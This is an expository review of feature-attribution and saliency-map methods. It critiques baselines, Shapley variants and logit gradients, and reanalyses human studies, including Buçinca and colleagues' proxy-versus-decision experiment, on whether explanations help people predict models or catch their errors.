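Integrated Gradients gave the same map for both networks when the baseline was a black image, because the value for black shifted along with all the others. Other shifts changed even this map. Kindermans and colleagues conclude that the affected methods attribute incorrectly. A more charitable reading is that a baseline of zero meant black for one network and white for the other, so the two maps showed attributions relative to different images. But someone who sees only the heatmap cannot know that routine preprocessing changed what the baseline represents. People can also alter maps deliberately without changing a model's predictions.

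Shapley methods have the same problem, since they have to fill in a value for each feature they treat as absent. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) illustrates this with a model that decides whether a moving company should hire someone. The model hires all men and no women, regardless of how well they lift. In the data, 50% of applicants are men who lift well, 40% are men who do not, and 10% are women, none of whom lift well. The table shows the attributions for a man who lifts well.

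| Method | How it fills in absent features | Being male | Lifting well |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | From applicants who share the features that are present | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| KernelSHAP | From all applicants | 0.10 | 0 |
| IME | From all possible values, with equal probability | 0.50 | 0 |

SHAP, as originally defined, gives half of the credit to a feature that the model never uses. This happens because every good lifter in the data is male, so knowing that an applicant lifts well is enough to predict a positive decision. These numbers would mislead an auditor looking for discrimination, even though all three methods are presented as having the axiomatic backing of Shapley values.

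### A true answer to a narrower question

Merrick and Taly still consider attributions useful for explaining why a prediction differs from the predictions for certain reference inputs. They say the user should choose those references to fit the question. If a student asks why an essay got a B+, the useful comparison is with essays that got an A−, not with all essays.

In one example, a model gave a rejected loan application a default risk of 0.28. When the application was compared with all applications, the applicant's credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each had an attribution of 0.00. When it was compared only with accepted applications, their attributions were 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The number of recently opened accounts had the largest attribution in both comparisons, but an applicant who saw only the first would wrongly conclude that credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio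 had played no part.

The reply also works for $f$ and $g$. With a baseline of 0.9 instead of 0, the attributions at $x = 1$ are 0.10 for $f$ and $-0.17$ for $g$, so the signs now match the slopes. The theorem doesn't apply if the user is asking about a neighborhood that includes 0.9. But with a single feature, this attribution is the difference between the model's outputs at 1 and 0.9, which is the direct test that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend.

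With several features, even a well-chosen baseline doesn't determine how to divide the credit among them, as the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ shows. Averaging over many references can also hide an effect. In a model of bicycle rentals, the hour of the day had a small average attribution even though it had the largest one in over 60% of individual comparisons. Merrick and Taly conclude that axioms do not guarantee a relevant explanation.

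### Which output the map explains

A map also depends on which of the network's outputs it explains. Take a classifier with two classes and the logits

$$S_A = 3x_1 + x_2, \qquad S_B = x_1 + x_2.$$

The probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits, $2x_1$, so $x_2$ has no effect on them. Adding $5x_2$ to both logits leaves the probabilities unchanged but changes the gradient of $S_A$ from $(3, 1)$ to $(3, 6)$. The gradient then makes $x_2$ look twice as important as $x_1$, even though only $x_1$ affects the class.

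Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that this works with any function of the image, so the gradient of a single logit is meaningless on its own. The gradient of the difference between two logits avoids the problem, and in the example it is $(2, 0)$ before and after the change. Maps computed from probabilities avoid it too. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) confirms this for an altered version of VGG19, an image classifier, whose logit maps were strongly distorted while its probability maps stayed the same. However, when the network is nearly certain, probabilities hardly respond to small changes, so their gradients are tiny.

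If the gradient of a logit can be almost anything, it is puzzling that ordinary networks produce gradient maps that resemble the object. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the logits also contain an implicit model of what images of each class look like. When they trained a network on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs, to bring this implicit model closer to the real images, the gradient maps became more structured, although accuracy fell from 78.0% to 72.2%. Pushing the implicit model away from the real images made the maps less structured. If they are right, a map that traces a dog may reflect what the network has learned about pictures of dogs in general, rather than why it chose "dog" over "cat". They also advise researchers who run pixel-removal tests to track probabilities or accuracy instead of logits.

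### How simple does the model have to be?

*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) looks for conditions under which attributions provide information. It starts with all the functions that a model could be, given its prediction for one input. An explanation is informative if it narrows these candidates to a less complex set, where complexity means the ability to fit random labels. Repeating the prediction is perfectly faithful but uninformative, because it rules out none of the candidates.

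By this standard, the gradient is informative for linear functions, because the gradient and the prediction together determine the whole function. It is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, or even a linear function with tiny, steep wiggles, since the slope at one point may then reflect only a wiggle. SHAP is informative for shallow decision trees but not for decision trees in general. The group worked with tabular data and left the consequences for image classifiers to future research.

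This standard is stricter than the one Bilodeau and colleagues use. A gradient can correctly predict the effect of a tiny change and still count as uninformative, because it gives almost no information about the function elsewhere. Günther and colleagues go too far when they call current explanations of single predictions meaningless unless the developer vouches for the model's simplicity or the explanation's stability. But their remedies are sensible. A developer could disclose a limit on how fast the model's output can change, or provide an explanation that holds throughout a neighborhood of the input.

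*VARSHAP* (2025) also responds to the theorem with a more local attribution, arguing that SHAP and Integrated Gradients fail because they depend on the model's behavior far from the input. A more local method would not remove a separate limit that *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) describes for rankings of correlated features. If two features carry nearly the same information, equally accurate models can rely on different ones, so a ranking that is faithful to each model may have to change with every retraining.

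## What did Buçinca and colleagues find when they replaced a proxy task with a real decision?

Axioms and randomization tests cannot show whether an explanation helps a person decide. To test this, researchers often use proxy tasks or ask participants to rate their trust in the AI, assuming that explanations that do well on these measures also improve decisions. Buçinca and colleagues tested this assumption by using the same questions in a proxy task and a decision task. Of two types of explanation, participants preferred one in the proxy task and the other in the decision task. The type they preferred when making decisions helped them less when the AI was wrong.

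### Two hypotheses and 24 plates of food

The first hypothesis was that results from a proxy task, where participants must study the explanations, may not predict results in realistic settings, where people concentrate on the decision. The second was that ratings such as trust and preference may not predict how well a person and an AI perform together. One clear counterexample is enough to support each of these "may not" hypotheses, but showing that proxy tasks usually mislead would take much more evidence.

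The participants saw photographs of 24 plates of food. For each plate, the question was whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI answered 75% of the questions correctly and gave two types of explanation:

- **Examples**, which the paper calls inductive explanations, were photographs of four other plates that the AI considered similar. Participants had to work out for themselves what the plates had in common.
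- **Ingredient lists**, which the paper calls deductive explanations, named the main ingredients that the AI had recognized. Participants could then apply what they knew about the fat in each one.

The explanations could reveal the AI's errors. In one case, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and its examples revealed the mistake. In another, it listed avocados and bacon as ingredients when the plate had apples and beets.

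Participants who received explanations answered 12 questions with each type, and the order of the types varied from person to person. The AI always made its errors at questions 4, 7, 11, 16, 22 and 23, so everyone saw three errors with each type.

Neither type of explanation is a saliency map, so the study can't show whether saliency maps are faithful or useful. It is still relevant to how researchers evaluate them, because testing saliency maps by asking people to predict outputs or rate their trust also assumes that the results carry over to real decisions. The food explanations could also look wrong when the AI was wrong, an advantage that a saliency map may lack.

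### Predicting the AI's answer

For the proxy task, the group recruited 200 American adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They analyzed the answers of the 183 people who passed simple attention checks, such as what color the sky is. Participants saw each plate, its true fat content and the AI's explanation, and answered the question "What will the AI decide?" The researchers revealed the fat content to test how well people understood the AI, not how much they knew about nutrition.

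Participants predicted the AI's answer correctly 64% of the time with either type of explanation. When the explanation was wrong, this fell to about 40%, again with no significant difference between the types. But participants trusted the AI slightly more when it gave examples, and 62% would have preferred that version for judging the fat content of food. They also rated the ingredient lists as more mentally demanding than the examples.

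Participants' accuracy of 64% was lower than the 75% they would have scored by ignoring the explanations and always predicting that the AI would be right. They could have done this because they knew the true fat content, and therefore the correct answer to every question. They may not have known how accurate the AI was, but their scores are not good evidence that the explanations helped them understand the AI. When the AI used the wrong examples or ingredients, participants still called them appropriate about half the time.

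### Making the decision

For the decision task, the group recruited 113 people on the same website and analyzed the answers of 102. These participants saw the same plates without the true fat content and had to judge for themselves whether each plate exceeded the limit. The researchers randomly divided them into three groups:

| Group | Participants | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 18 | 46% |
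| AI's recommendation only | 19 | 68% |
| AI's recommendation with explanations | 65 | 74% |

The recommendations helped a great deal, and adding explanations appeared to help a little more. Participants who saw explanations also trusted the AI more than those who saw only its recommendations (average ratings of 3.56 and 3.17 out of 5).

The next table compares the two types of explanation in both tasks. Trust and helpfulness are average ratings out of 5.

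| Task | Measure | Examples | Ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy task | Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| | Correct predictions when the explanation was wrong | 40% | 41% |
| | Trust | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| | Share who preferred this type | 62% | 38% |
| Decision task | Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| | Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| | Trust | 3.44 | 3.68 |
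| | Helpfulness | 3.65 | 3.92 |
| | Share who preferred this type | 37% | 63% |

The preference for examples in the proxy task became a preference for ingredient lists in the decision task. Buçinca and colleagues compared the two types within each task but reported no test of the reversal itself. A rough calculation suggests that it was not due to chance. The share of participants who preferred examples fell by 25 percentage points, from 62% of 183 people to 37% of 65. The standard error of that difference is

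$$\sqrt{\frac{0.62 \times 0.38}{183} + \frac{0.37 \times 0.63}{65}} \approx 0.07,$$

or 7 percentage points, so the drop is more than three times its standard error.

The proxy ratings did not predict which type people would prefer once they had to make decisions, and this reversal is the best evidence for the first hypothesis. The evidence from accuracy is more mixed. The proxy task did not show that examples would help people more when the AI was wrong, but it did correctly indicate that overall accuracy would not differ significantly between the two types. A designer who chose examples because of the proxy ratings would also have picked the type that helped people catch more errors.

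The second hypothesis concerns the comparison between explanation types within the decision task. Participants preferred the AI and trusted it more when it gave ingredient lists than when it gave examples, but they overruled its mistakes less often with lists. Each participant encountered three AI errors with each type of explanation, and avoided an average of 1.9 with examples and 1.4 with lists. These are group averages, so they don't show whether the people who preferred lists also made worse decisions with them. A preference for lists could still be reasonable, because participants did slightly better with lists when the AI was right.

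### Was the team better than the AI?

Buçinca and colleagues describe the goal as a team that performs better than either the person or the AI alone. With explanations, participants got 74% of the answers right, far more than the 46% that people managed without the AI. But the AI alone got 75%, so participants would have done at least as well by accepting every recommendation.

The scores for right and wrong recommendations show where the team lost its advantage. The AI was right three-quarters of the time, so the overall accuracy with each type was about

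$$0.75 \times 0.78 + 0.25 \times 0.63 = 0.74 \quad \text{(examples)},$$

$$0.75 \times 0.81 + 0.25 \times 0.48 = 0.73 \quad \text{(lists)}.$$

At these rates, a person who answered all 24 questions with examples would correct 3.8 of the AI's 6 errors but reject 4.0 of its 18 correct answers. With lists, the person would correct 2.9 errors and reject 3.4 correct answers. In both cases, the person would get slightly fewer questions right than the AI alone.

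The better type of explanation also depends on how often the AI is wrong. If $e$ is its error rate, lists lead to more correct decisions when

$$0.81(1-e) + 0.48e > 0.78(1-e) + 0.63e,$$

which simplifies to $0.03(1-e) > 0.15e$, or $e < 1/6$. For an AI that is wrong one time in ten, people would get 77.7% right with lists and 76.5% with examples. This calculation takes the measured percentages at face value. The difference between 78% and 81% was not statistically significant, and people might accept advice more readily from a more accurate AI. If they did not, both teams would do much worse than the AI alone, which would be right 90% of the time.

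Counting correct answers also gives every mistake the same weight. Suppose accepting a wrong recommendation does five times as much harm as rejecting a correct one. Examples would then be the better choice whenever the AI was wrong more than about 4% of the time. So even with an average score from a decision task, we need to know the AI's error rate and how much harm each kind of mistake does to choose which explanation to use.

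### What changed when people thought aloud

To learn why people preferred one type of explanation, the group asked 11 people, mostly graduate students, to do the decision task in person and describe their thoughts as they worked. Eight preferred examples, nine said they trusted examples more, and ten found them easier to understand. They were making real decisions, but their preferences matched those from the proxy task.

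Participants' comments suggest that they used examples and lists differently. With examples, one participant often judged the plate first and then used the AI's recommendation as confirmation. With lists, participants thought more about the explanation and the recommendation before deciding. Some liked the examples because they saw the photographs as data supporting the AI's answer. A participant who preferred lists reasoned that if the AI could recognize steak, it probably knew more than they did about the fat in steak.

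The kind of mistake the AI made also affected trust. Participants were more forgiving of a mistake that seemed reasonable for an AI than of one that didn't fit its other mistakes. One participant thought the AI judged food by its shape and color, and could not understand why it failed on one dessert after recognizing others.

Buçinca and colleagues suspect that thinking aloud made people study the explanations more closely, as the proxy task had. If so, a standard method for studying how people use a system changes how they use it. But the difference may also have arisen because graduate students and online workers have different preferences, or by chance, since the sample was tiny. If people had no preference overall, a split of eight to three or wider would occur about 23% of the time.

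One observation from the think-aloud study also conflicts with the online results. Many participants said examples made errors easier to spot, yet they agreed with wrong recommendations more often when they saw examples. Some did not notice that the plate differed from the four examples, while others thought it was similar enough. The group gives no counts for this, so the evidence is weak, but the study does not confirm that examples protect people from the AI's mistakes.

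### Does mental effort explain the results?

Buçinca and colleagues attribute these results to people's tendency to avoid mental effort when they can. The proxy task forced participants to study the explanations, so they preferred examples, which were less demanding than lists. In the decision task, they could answer without looking at the explanations. The researchers suspect that participants found the lists too demanding and accepted the AI's recommendation instead. They add that an explanation that requires more thought may make the AI seem more competent, which would explain the greater trust in lists.

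This account is plausible, but the experiments did not test it directly. Buçinca and colleagues asked about mental demand only in the proxy task, so they don't know whether people found lists more demanding when making decisions. The time spent also doesn't suggest that people put less effort into the decisions, since the decision task took 10 minutes on average and the proxy task took 7. However, these times may include the questionnaires, and they cover both types of explanation together.

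Each question had only two possible answers, so participants' accuracy shows how often they followed the AI. They accepted 52% of its wrong recommendations when shown lists and 37% when shown examples, but accepted its correct ones at similar rates, 81% and 78%. If lists had simply made people defer to the AI, acceptance of wrong and correct recommendations should have risen by similar amounts. A simpler explanation may be that mistakes were harder to recognize in a list of words than in a row of photographs. This would explain the difference in accuracy, but not why preferences reversed between the tasks.

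### How far the results reach

The proxy task and the decision task differed in ways the researchers did not intend to compare, and any of these differences could have contributed to the reversal. Only participants in the proxy task knew the true fat content, which may have affected how they judged the AI. The explanations in the decision task also stated what the AI recommended. The researchers recruited the two groups separately and paid them 2 dollars for the proxy task and 5 dollars for the decision task. Isolating the effect of the task would require assigning people to the two tasks at random and keeping everything else as similar as possible.

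The comparison groups in the decision task had only 18 and 19 people. The group without AI was 46% accurate, below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that the participants could hardly judge the fat content on their own. Radiologists know far more about reading scans, and may use an explanation differently.

The benefit of explanations over bare recommendations, 74% compared with 68%, is also less certain than the reported $p = .02$ suggests. The statistical test appears to treat the 2,016 answers as independent, although they came from only 84 people. A rough calculation gives a $p$-value of about .09 if participants' underlying accuracy varied by a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The comparison of examples and lists when the AI was wrong does not have this problem, because the test compared the two types within each of the 65 participants.

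People overruled the AI's errors more often with examples than with lists. But Buçinca and colleagues did not report how often people accepted the AI's mistakes when they saw its recommendations without explanations, so the results do not show whether either type of explanation reduced or increased over-reliance.

The differences in ratings were also small. On the five-point scale, average trust differed by 0.15 in the proxy task and 0.24 in the decision task. The $p$-value reported for the difference in mental demand is wrong. The paper gives $F = 7.75$ and $p = .0006$, but that value of $F$ implies a $p$-value of about .006, which is still statistically significant.

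Buçinca and colleagues report that they repeated both online experiments with almost the same setup and again found significant main results. This makes it less likely that the original results were due to chance. But they give no sample sizes or scores for the repeat, and it could not have corrected flaws that both versions shared. The study is fairly convincing evidence that proxy tasks and ratings can mislead, but it is much weaker evidence of how often they mislead, or of whether examples are better than lists, because it covers one kind of decision and one simulated AI.

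### What later studies found

No independent group seems to have published a replication of the food experiment. Several later studies have compared similar types of explanation in other decisions, with conflicting results.

The study that agrees most closely is *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023), in which 26 people predicted incomes and classified short biographies with an AI's help. Explanations that scored the importance of each feature increased over-reliance, while examples reduced it and helped people and the AI together outperform either alone. But the examples showed the correct answers as well as the AI's predictions, so participants could see when the AI had been wrong on a similar case. Participants were also thinking aloud, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge may have made them more attentive.

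The results were less encouraging in *Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021), which compared example-based and rule-based explanations of a system's advice for people with diabetes. The rules slightly improved people's understanding of the system, but neither type of explanation led to better decisions than no explanation. Both types also seemed to persuade people to follow incorrect advice. The study supports Buçinca and colleagues' first hypothesis, because better understanding of the system did not lead to better decisions.

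Examples did worse in two further studies. In *Effects of AI and Logic-Style Explanations on Users' Decisions* (2023), Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues had 659 people identify handwritten digits with the help of a neural network. Compared with no explanation, examples multiplied the odds that a person would agree with the network by about 3.8 when it was confident and 3.7 when it was uncertain. The group describes this as over-reliance, although they did not test whether the effect was different for wrong answers. The examples all came from the class the network had predicted, so if it misread a sloppy 4 as a 9, the person would see similar-looking nines, which could make the mistake more convincing.

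The study also tested explanations that highlighted areas of the image, the type closest to a saliency map. Highlights made people less likely to agree with the network when it was confident and more likely to agree when it was uncertain, the opposite of what a designer would want. The highlights had no clear effect on accuracy.

The same researchers then tested 184 people with little or no trading experience in *Supporting High-Uncertainty Decisions through AI and Logic-Style Explanations* (2023). Participants decided whether to buy or sell stocks. When the AI was confident, they chose correctly 43.0% of the time with examples, 50.5% with rule-like explanations and 52.5% with explanations showing which features mattered. The researchers suggest that comparing several stock charts takes so much effort that people ignore the examples, whereas comparing photographs is easy. This fits the idea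 that effort matters, but the ranking from the food experiment does not apply to every decision. A decision task in one field may therefore be a poor guide to decisions in another, just as a proxy task can be.

Few papers on explainable AI include any experiments with people. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) found human evaluations in only 128 of 18,254. The keyword search may have missed some, but the share would still be small if the true number were several times higher.

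*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) still defends prediction as a first test. It acknowledges that success on proxy tasks does not necessarily carry over to decisions, but argues that explanations are unlikely to improve decisions if they cannot help people predict the AI's answers even in a controlled setting. Its participants had no relevant knowledge or visual intuition to rely on, so they could do better than chance only by learning something about the AI's rule. In the food experiment, by contrast, participants knew the correct answers and could predict most of the AI's answers without understanding the AI. A better-designed prediction task avoids this flaw, but it still requires participants to study the explanation, which people making real decisions may not do.

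## Do saliency maps help people predict a model or catch its errors?

The food experiment did not include saliency maps, but other researchers have tested whether maps help people predict a model's output or judge whether an output is right. The maps often made little or no difference. They helped most when people only needed to know which part of the image the network relied on, as with a classifier that recognizes wolves by the snow behind them.

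### Predicting a model's answers

An early test used visual question answering (VQA), in which a model receives a photograph and a question, such as "What room is this?", and picks one of 1,000 answers. Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues recruited 280 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk for *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (2018). Some predicted whether the model would answer correctly, and others predicted its exact answer. Each person saw one question paired with 100 photographs, 50 for practice and 50 for the test.

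| | Whether the model would be right | The model's exact answer |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 58% | 31% |
| People without feedback during practice | 63% | 21% |
| People with feedback during practice | 76% | 51% |

The simple rule was to predict that the model is always right or, when predicting its exact answer, to give its most common answer to that question. Feedback helped because the model had habits that people could learn. For example, it often answered "no" to "Is it raining?" whatever the photograph showed.

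The group then added one of three explanations: a Grad-CAM map, a bar chart of the model's confidence in its top five answers, or an attention map, which shows how much weight the model gave to each part of the photograph and each word. None made a statistically significant difference, with or without feedback. The study spread 280 people over two tasks and many conditions, so it could have missed a small benefit.

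The Grad-CAM maps did contain clues to the model's failures. A small neural network predicted failures with 73% accuracy when it received the question and the map, and with 65% accuracy when it received the question and ordinary image features instead. But the network learned from a large dataset, while people had only 50 practice photographs. When Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried the task themselves, they found it easy to see nonexistent patterns in the explanations.

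### How an explanation can give away the answer

A study that asks people to predict a model's output while showing them the explanation of that same output may measure only how well they can read the answer off the explanation. For example, a method could put a bright spot in the left corner of the map when the network answers "cat" and in the right corner when it answers "dog". Anyone who noticed this could predict every answer from the maps without learning anything about the network's reasons. Some real explanations also reveal the answer. LIME, for instance, usually comes with the probability that the model assigns to its answer.

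*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) avoided this by explaining some inputs and testing people on others. Participants studied 16 examples and predicted the model's output for new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and made the predictions again. In a second test, participants saw the explanation for one input and predicted the output for an edited version of that input. Half of the model's outputs were wrong, so people could not succeed by giving the true answer, as they could in the proxy task with the plates of food.

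Thirty-two students completed 39 of these tests. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than 50,000 dollars. LIME, which scores individual words or attributes, raised students' accuracy on the personal records by 11.3 percentage points, with a margin of error of 8.8, from an average of about 71%. On the reviews it raised accuracy by 1.0 point, with a margin of 9.6, so the study doesn't rule out a useful benefit there. None of the other four methods produced a statistically significant gain on either dataset. Even LIME's gain on the personal records is uncertain, because its $p$-value was .014 and a strict correction for ten comparisons would require .005.

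One possible reason for the difference is that every personal record has the same attributes, so what people learn about the weight of "education" in one record carries over to the next. Two film reviews, by contrast, may share hardly any words.

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in 14 photographs. For each photograph, participants saw 12 similar examples with the network's results. Half of the participants also saw LRP maps of the examples, but nobody saw a map of the test photograph.

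People with maps predicted the network's answer correctly 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for people without ($p = .045$). Over 14 photographs, that difference is less than one additional correct prediction. The network reported the animal in ten of the 14, four times wrongly, so someone who always answered "yes" would have scored 71%. Participants did not know how often the network reported the animal, but scoring below 71% even with maps shows how little they understood about the network.

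Participants had particular trouble predicting the network's errors. Across all groups, they correctly predicted 47% of the false detections and 37% of the misses. The paper's conclusion gives 49% and 44%, which would fit the other results if these figures cover only people who saw maps. If so, the maps helped mainly with animals that the network missed. But Alqaraawi and colleagues caution that their design doesn't support conclusions about separate types of error.

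The maps did change what people noticed. Among participants who saw maps, 84% of the features they thought the network used were things a map could highlight, such as ears or legs, compared with 55% among those without maps. The maps may also have distracted participants from properties of the whole image, such as contrast or lighting, which a map cannot highlight. The method used to make the maps, LRP-$\alpha_2\beta_1$, may also have limited their benefit, because it is one of the rules that Sixt and colleagues found to be nearly independent of the class.

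### Judging whether a prediction is right

Most users care less about predicting a model than about knowing when to accept its answer. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) showed 320 laypeople photographs with the label and confidence score from a ResNet-34 classifier, and asked whether the label was right. One experiment used everyday objects from ImageNet and the other used 120 dog breeds. About a third of the labels were right. The rest were ordinary mistakes or came from adversarial images, which the researchers had altered slightly to make the classifier fail.

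Some participants saw only the label and the score. Others also saw one of four aids:

| Aid | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Salient-object detector | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Extremal Perturbation is a saliency method that searches for the pixels that give the class the highest score. The salient-object detector highlights the most conspicuous object without using the classifier. The similar photographs came from the training images of the predicted class.

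On ImageNet, people did significantly better with the similar photographs than with Grad-CAM, and their results with the three heatmaps did not differ significantly. On dog breeds, people did significantly worse with either Extremal Perturbation or the similar photographs than with the score alone. A person who rejected every dog-breed label would have been right about 67% of the time, more often than any of the groups that judged those labels.

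The results look better for ordinary ImageNet photographs with errors at their usual rate. A program that accepted every label with a confidence of at least 0.55 was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw the confidence score were right 84.8% of the time, and people who also saw a heatmap were right up to 88.8% of the time. But the salient-object detector's heatmaps improved accuracy about as much as the real saliency maps did, so the gain doesn't show that people learned anything about the classifier. People who saw the detector's heatmaps rejected more labels, which helps whenever the classifier is wrong.

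On ordinary photographs of dogs, people shown the classifier's score or a heatmap were less accurate than the classifier alone, which was right 81.1% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that laypeople know enough about everyday objects to correct the classifier, but not enough about dog breeds.

### Do maps make wrong predictions look right?

For *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 small studies with 50 people each. In one task, participants saw a photograph and an explanation of the classifier's prediction, but not the class name, and judged whether the prediction was right. Two of the explanations were heatmaps, one from Grad-CAM and one from BagNet, a classifier that adds up evidence from small patches and so produces its own map.

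| | Right predictions that people believed | Wrong predictions that people believed |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, bird species | 72% | 67% |
| BagNet, bird species | 76% | 58% |
| Grad-CAM, ImageNet | 71% | 55% |
| BagNet, ImageNet | 66% | 64% |

Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias and conclude that explanations inspire trust even in wrong predictions. Participants could barely tell right predictions from wrong ones, but because they all saw explanations, the results don't show that the maps made the wrong predictions more convincing. Participants may have assumed that a classifier is usually right. Kim and colleagues left out a group without explanations because it would have had no relevant information to go on, but including one would have revealed this assumption. Nguyen and colleagues did include such a group. On adversarial photographs of dogs, people who saw a heatmap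 or similar photographs tended to accept more wrong labels than people who saw only the classifier's score.

In a second task, participants saw maps for four possible classes and picked the class they thought was correct. Using Grad-CAM maps to identify bird species, they chose correctly 71% of the time when the classifier was right. When it was wrong, they chose correctly only 26% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so they were no help in correcting its errors.

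BagNet allows an unusual test of whether people can read saliency maps at all. It always predicts the class with the strongest map, so the four maps together are enough to work out its prediction. Yet when asked which bird species BagNet had predicted, participants were right only 50% of the time when its prediction was correct and 30% when it was wrong.

### Wolves, leaves and foxes

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) report the clearest favorable results in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. They tested the same six saliency methods on three problems, recruiting 1,150 people and analyzing the answers of 723. Each participant studied five photographs with the network's answers, predicted its answers for seven new ones, and repeated this twice. Maps appeared only with the photographs that people studied. Each person took part in only one condition, whereas Hase and Bansal had tested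 the same people first without explanations and then with them, so practice could have improved the later scores.

Colin and colleagues measure the usefulness of a method as a ratio,

$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P\big(\psi^{(K)}(x) = f(x)\big)}{P\big(\psi^{(0)}(x) = f(x)\big)},$$

where $f(x)$ is the network's answer, $\psi^{(K)}(x)$ is the prediction of a person who has studied $K$ photographs with maps, and $\psi^{(0)}(x)$ is the prediction of a person who has studied the same photographs without them. A value above 1 means that the maps helped. The next table gives the underlying accuracy, averaged over the three rounds.

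| Participants studied | Husky or wolf | Two families of leaves | Two species of fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| No maps | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Sham maps | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Gradient | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |

The first network had learned to tell huskies from wolves by the background, and Grad-CAM helped most with it, with a utility of $82.5/61.6 = 1.34$. The second network used the outline of leaves to classify them, although laypeople cannot tell these leaves apart. The gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients all helped significantly with this network. The third network distinguished kit foxes from red foxes and was wrong on half of the photographs shown. No method made a significant difference for it.

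The sham maps came from a program that estimates, without using the network, which parts of an image attract attention. They rule out the possibility that any heatmap would help by making people look more carefully. The sham maps slightly raised accuracy on the leaves, so Colin and colleagues go too far when they conclude that a wrong explanation is worse than none.

### Where the network looked and what it saw there

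Colin and colleagues explain these results by distinguishing where a feature is in the image from what it is. A map can show that a network relies on a fox's ears, but not whether it responds to their length, shape or color. Location is enough to reveal the rule for the huskies and wolves, because the map highlights the background, but not for the foxes, because both species have ears in the same place.

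To test this, they estimated how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes would look to a person. The maps helped less when the regions were more similar, and for the foxes the similarity was high with every method. This supports the explanation, but they tested only three problems, which also differed in other ways. For example, the husky network followed one simple rule, while the fox network may have had no rule that anyone could learn from 15 photographs. If so, better explanations of the same kind would not have helped either.

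The two leaf families look much alike, but a map could direct people to the veins or the edge of a leaf, where they could see the difference for themselves. So a map may also help when viewers can recognize what matters once someone points to it. This would explain why heatmaps helped laypeople more with everyday objects than with dog breeds.

With newer models, too, a map can highlight the right place when the answer is wrong. In one test from *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about images, attended to the right part of the picture but still gave the wrong count. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) reports that such models often find the right evidence and fail to use it. Neither study tested people, and attention maps may not reflect how a model reached its answer. But a user who saw a heatmap on the right objects would have no reason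 to doubt the count.

Documents are an easier case, because a box around the total on an invoice also shows the reader what the total is. *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (2026) reports a small user study by the system's own developers, in which participants reliably distinguished right from wrong answers with the help of the system's built-in highlights. It is not a flaw that the highlights reveal the answer when the task is to check that answer rather than to predict the model.

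Evidence that saliency maps help people is harder to find for vision transformers. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) compares maps from transformers and other networks with recordings of where people look. A close match makes a map plausible, but doesn't show that it would help anyone predict the model or catch its mistakes.

### Do maps with better automatic scores help people more?

Developers usually use automatic scores to choose between saliency methods, but in the studies that checked, these scores mostly did not predict how much the methods helped people.

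Nguyen and colleagues scored saliency maps in three ways, each comparing the map with a box drawn around the object. One score, the pointing game, checks whether the map's brightest point lies inside the box. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlation between these scores and people's accuracy ranged from 0.15 to 0.22. For Grad-CAM on the dog dataset, and for Extremal Perturbation on both datasets, it ranged from −0.12 to 0.07. These figures cover only photographs that the classifier had labeled correctly, so they don't show whether a well-placed map helps people reject a wrong answer. Kim and colleagues also found almost no correlation between the placement of Grad-CAM maps and participants' confidence in the prediction.

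Colin and colleagues compared each method's usefulness with its deletion score, which is meant to measure faithfulness, and found a weak and possibly negative relationship. On the huskies and the leaves, some of the least useful methods had some of the best deletion scores. The comparison covered only six methods and three problems, too few to establish that more faithful maps are less useful. But it suggests that the method with the best deletion score may not be the one that helps people most.

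### What happens with clinicians

Clinicians can often judge what a map points to, so maps should help them more than they help laypeople, and some results fit this. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) cites an experiment by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists looking for lung lesions on chest X-rays were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with saliency maps than with the AI's predictions alone. They were also more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. Location matters a great deal in this task, and a radiologist can inspect the highlighted spot.

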